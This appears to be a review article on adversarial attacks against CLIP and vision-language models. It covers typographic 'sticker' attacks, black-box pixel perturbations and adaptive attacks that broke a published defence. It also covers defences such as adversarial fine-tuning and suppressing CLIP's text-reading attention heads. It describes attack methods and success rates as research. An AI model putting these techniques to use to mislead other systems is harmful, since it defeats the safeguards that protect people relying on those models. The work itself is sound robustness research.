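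These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. Zhao and colleagues had another language model judge whether the victim's description resembled the target picture, with a fairly low threshold. When a description had to match every keyword people had assigned to the target, the rate on GPT-6 Astra was 20%. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that another transferred attack's success rate on Gemini-3.5-Flash fell from 85% to 29% as the threshold rose.

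Text attacks still work on many models without any such preparation. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models, in which text in the picture lowered accuracy by 26% on average. Comparing that figure with the success rates for GPT-6 Astra doesn't show which attack works better, because the 26% is lost accuracy across many models, while the success rates are how often a model describes a chosen picture.

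## How the post was used, and what became of both weaknesses by 2026

At least two later papers cite Fort's sticker post, and both cite it for the stickers, not for the claim in its title. In *CLIP4STR*, Zhao, Quan and colleagues (2023) wanted a program that reads words in photographs, such as those on shop signs. Their opening experiment, which was inspired by Fort according to a footnote, uses the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and the ten CIFAR-10 class names. CLIP labelled a photo of a cat "cat" with 98% confidence, but when the photo had the word "horse" on it, CLIP labelled it "horse" with the same confidence.

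They then distorted the word. CLIP still gave "horse" 98% or 99% when they rotated, curved or blurred the text. When they covered part of the word, "horse" dropped to 50% and "cat" rose back to 46%. This is a single photo, but it fits Fort's observations that CLIP's reading is hard to disrupt and that CLIP recognizes the real object again once the word weakens. Zhao, Quan and colleagues saw this reading ability as useful and trained CLIP further on millions of pictures of real text. Their largest version read 99.5% of the words in a standard test of 3,000 images.

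Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024), in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, cite the post in their review of earlier work as a study of text stickers. They don't mention Fort's pixel result there, although pixel attacks are their own subject. Their attacker sees only the model's output probabilities and may change 4, 9 or 16 pixels, each to any colour. The attack starts with 300 random sets of pixels, mixes them to make new sets, keeps the most successful and repeats this up to 100 times.

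Botocan and colleagues ran the attack on 100 ImageNet pictures that ViT-B/32 had labelled correctly. Changing four scattered pixels produced the chosen wrong class for 50% of the pictures, and changing 16 did so for 68%. The figure for written class names on the same version of CLIP was 13.1% in the 2024 benchmark by Wang and co-authors. So a pixel attack can beat text without access to the model's weights, at least when the attacker can query the model up to 30,000 times per picture. They changed the pixels after the program had resized the picture for CLIP, so an attacker who can only submit an ordinary photo would have a harder job.

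### Fort's later work on pixel attacks

Fort returned to CLIP in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022). An out-of-distribution detector is a program that flags pictures unlike those a system was built for. CLIP can do this if someone gives it one list of familiar class names and another of unfamiliar ones. The score is the picture's best similarity with a familiar name minus its best similarity with an unfamiliar one:

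$$\text{score}(x)=\max_{i\,\in\,\text{familiar}} s_i-\max_{j\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} s_j$$

Fort treated the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset, as familiar and the classes of CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar. He measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random familiar picture scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

CLIP's AUROC was 94.68% before the attack. Fort then perturbed 128 CIFAR-10 pictures to look familiar, and changes of at most 1/255 brought the AUROC below 10%, so a perturbed unfamiliar picture scored as more familiar than a familiar one more than nine times in ten. CLIP was the least robust method in the study. The most robust single detector, built on a Vision Transformer trained further on CIFAR-100, fell from 97.11% to 71.84%.

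Fort didn't specify in the March 2021 post whether he perturbed the small CIFAR-10 pictures or enlarged copies. In the 2022 paper, he compared the two for one of the Vision Transformer detectors, at the same limit of 1/255. Attacks on pictures enlarged to 384 pixels cut the AUROC from 97.98% to 41.33%, while attacks on the original 32-pixel pictures cut it only to 93.11%. The comparison used 32 pictures and a different model from CLIP, but if Fort perturbed enlarged pictures in 2021, the enlargement probably made it easier to change CLIP's labels.

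In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence for image classifiers. They gave a classifier several noisy copies of each picture at different resolutions and combined the predictions of its internal layers, because an attack that makes the last layer predict "car" often leaves earlier layers predicting "dog". They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under changes of up to 8/255, with no training on attacked images. In November 2024, Jie Zhang and three colleagues reported an attack that cut the accuracy to almost zero, but Fort found a bug in their code. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so the total change could reach 160/255. In his reply, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*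 (2025), Fort reported that a stronger version of the model kept over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under correctly limited attacks. He added that some successful attacks also fooled people, such as a lecture audience that took a perturbed house for a road when given a few classes to choose from. In their corrected re-evaluation, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues thanked Fort for finding the bug and reported 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. The two sides tested different versions of the model, but both results are far below the original claim.

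### An explanation for why pixel attacks persist

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli try to explain why this weakness has been so hard to remove in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). They cite Fort's January 2021 post as evidence that CLIP has it, but they don't cite the sticker post. Their explanation concerns the set of all pictures that a model confidently assigns to one class, and the number of independent directions in which those pictures vary.

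To sample this set for CLIP, they started from random coloured noise and followed the gradient until the picture's cosine similarity with a caption reached 0.6. Ordinary photographs reach only about 0.3 with a simple caption, and noise about 0.25. They then computed the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the samples' covariance matrix, which record how much the samples vary in each direction, and combined them into a measure called the participation ratio:

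$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

If the pictures varied equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, $d$ would be 20. For photographs of a given kind of scene, such as bedrooms, $d$ was about 20. For CLIP's set for the caption "a photo of a bedroom", it was above 135,000, out of 150,528 possible directions. It was about the same for a caption of random letters, and all the samples looked like noise to people.

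A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every picture, so a small step should be enough to enter it. Salvatore and colleagues calculated this for a simplified case, an ellipsoid in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid was about 500 when the ellipsoid had few dimensions and about 50 when it had all 3,072. They also compared 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that those with lower-dimensional sets resisted attacks better. Even the most robust classifier's set had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with about 10 for natural pictures of one class.

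The correlation is good evidence that the two properties go together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. Every sample began as noise, which varies in all directions, so if a model needs only a tiny change to become confident, the finished samples will still vary in all directions. The high dimension may then be another measure of the weakness, and reducing the dimension in some other way might not make a model robust.

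### Training CLIP to resist pixel changes

The most dependable defence so far is to train a model on attacked pictures. For CLIP, researchers do this by training the finished model further, which they call adversarial fine-tuning. An early version by Mao and colleagues in 2023 used labelled pictures and the captions of their classes.

*Robust CLIP* (2024) describes a version that needs no labels. Let $\phi_0$ be the original image encoder, $\phi$ the encoder in training, and $z$ an altered copy of the picture $x$. The training solves

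$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

For each training picture, an attack searches within the budget $\varepsilon$ for the change that moves the new encoder's vector furthest from the original encoder's vector for the clean picture. Training then adjusts the new encoder to shrink that distance. Because the target is CLIP's own vector, CLIP's text encoder still works with the new image encoder, and developers can put the new image encoder into a system that already uses CLIP.

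With changes of up to 2/255, the original model's average zero-shot accuracy was 0%, and the fine-tuned versions kept about 43% to 46%. This is a large improvement, because 2/255 is about four times the change needed to make ViT-B/32 fail on the median CIFAR-10 picture. But 2/255 is still small compared with the 16/255 that Zhao, Li and colleagues used in 2026 against commercial models. Researchers have spent more years making ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers robust, and one of the most robust that Salvatore and colleagues studied keeps 71% at 8/255. Robust models also tend to be less accurate on unaltered pictures. Zhang and colleagues describe 90% on clean CIFAR-10 as higher than most robust classifiers reach.

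### Defences that act on each incoming picture

Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation, so other researchers leave CLIP's weights unchanged and try to undo the attack when CLIP receives a picture. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) proposes adding a counterattack to the picture before classifying it. The counterattack is a small perturbation that pushes the picture's vector away from where the attacker left it. *CLIPure* (2025) cleans the vector directly instead of changing the pixels.

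The accuracy of a defence like this depends on whether the attack used to test it takes the defence into account. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's method is a useful example, though it protects ordinary classifiers and also involves training. Zhang and colleagues ran a series of increasingly well-adapted attacks on it, using 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and changes of up to 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
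|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 61.8% |
| 500 plain gradient steps | 54.0% |
| The same, computed on a copy that averages the layers' answers | 32.6% |
| Also averaging the gradient over the defence's random noise | 27.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

The defence had made the gradient misleading without removing the nearby adversarial examples. Its rule for combining the layers and its random noise both sent the attacker's steps in poor directions. Zhang and colleagues got around both with techniques other researchers had already published. In their view, defences with neither a mathematical guarantee nor adversarial training "all end up broken without exception".

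A counterattack or a cleaning step also adds a computation between the picture and the answer. An attacker who knows about the step can try to compute gradients through it or through a simpler copy of it. A defence's accuracy under an attack aimed at plain CLIP is therefore only an upper limit on its accuracy against such an attacker.

### Switching off CLIP's reading

*Not What You Asked For* calls SCAM, the benchmark used to measure the 26% average loss of accuracy under text attacks, the largest collection of real-world typographic attacks to date. The paper also describes SceneTAP, which uses a language model to plan what to write and where, so that the text looks natural in the scene. SceneTAP misled strong models even when the text was physically present.

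One defence changes the captions. In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) trained a piece of text to go in front of each class name, so that the caption would match the object and not its written name. To see what the prefix did, they used CLIP to guide an image generator. For words such as "peas" and "corn", the generator often wrote the word into the picture, but with the prefix it drew the vegetables, with nonsense strings in place of the word.

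Later defences change the image encoder. A Vision Transformer keeps a vector for each patch of the picture and one extra vector, the class token, which gathers information from the patches and ends up as the vector for the whole picture. Information moves through units called attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the patches and to the class token, and these weights determine how much each contributes. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced CLIP's reading to a limited number of heads by checking which of them attend to written words. They tested heads one at a time on labelled pictures, then changed the weights in the chosen heads. If $a_0$ is the class token's weight on itself and $a_i$ its weight on patch $i$, the new weights are

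$$a'_0=\alpha,\qquad a'_i=a_i\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\sum_{j\ge 1}a_j}$$

At $\alpha=1$, the head passes no information from the patches to the class token. The other heads still pass patch information to it, so CLIP can still recognize the object.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, made the same change to the weights but found the heads without class labels. They trained a small network to break each head's output into many features, only a few of which are active for any picture. For each feature, they collected the pictures that activate it most and computed the average cosine similarity between those pictures' CLIP vectors, which they called the clarity score. A feature for a written word scores lower than one for Siamese cats, because the pictures that activate it have little in common except the word. Heads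 with unusually low scores for their layer are probably reading heads.

Their second score measures how much a feature depends on the patches that contain writing. In the last fifth of the network, the same heads mostly stood out on both scores, which is good evidence that these were the right ones. The results below are averages over five versions of CLIP. RTA-100, Azuma and Matsui's test set, has 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words, and the last column uses ImageNet pictures with text added by an image-editing model.

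| Defence | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Learned prefix (Azuma and Matsui) | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| *Dyslexify* | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Clarity score (Liu and colleagues) | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Text score (Liu and colleagues) | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

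All four defences recover a good deal of accuracy with little downside, and the newest ones do best overall. Their lead over *Dyslexify* is less certain than it appears in the table, because Hufe and colleagues had reported 72.2% for it on PAINT using more data, slightly above both of Liu and colleagues' results. The text score also relies on some labels, since Liu and colleagues chose its threshold on a small set of pictures with added text. The table doesn't give accuracy for the same photographs without the misleading words, so it's unclear how many of the remaining errors the words cause.

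The loss of accuracy on clean pictures was also sometimes larger than the average. For the largest model, switching off the reading heads lowered clean accuracy by as much as 2.9 points. Liu and colleagues reduced this loss to 0.4 points by switching a head off only when its output was unusually strong compared with its output on text-free pictures. CLIP can then also use its reading heads on pictures that don't trigger the defence, although a harmless shop sign might trigger it as easily as an attack.

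### Whether a defence against one attack helps with the other

Liu and colleagues report only attacks that use writing in their main experiments, and Zhang and colleagues attack Fort's defence only with pixel changes. Neither study tests whether a defence against one kind of attack also works against the other.

Adversarial fine-tuning probably gives little protection against stickers. A sticker that changes colour values by half their range is making a change about 64 times as large as a limit of 2/255. The training in *Robust CLIP* also teaches the new encoder to copy the original's vector for each clean picture. If a training picture contains writing, that vector already reflects the word, so the new encoder should learn to respond to writing as well.

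Switching off the reading heads probably does little against a white-box pixel attack, because the attacker can still compute gradients through the other heads. Fort's perturbations also worked almost as well when he left the sticker untouched. This defence might do more against Huang and colleagues' perturbations, if the text-like marks in many of them work by activating the reading heads.
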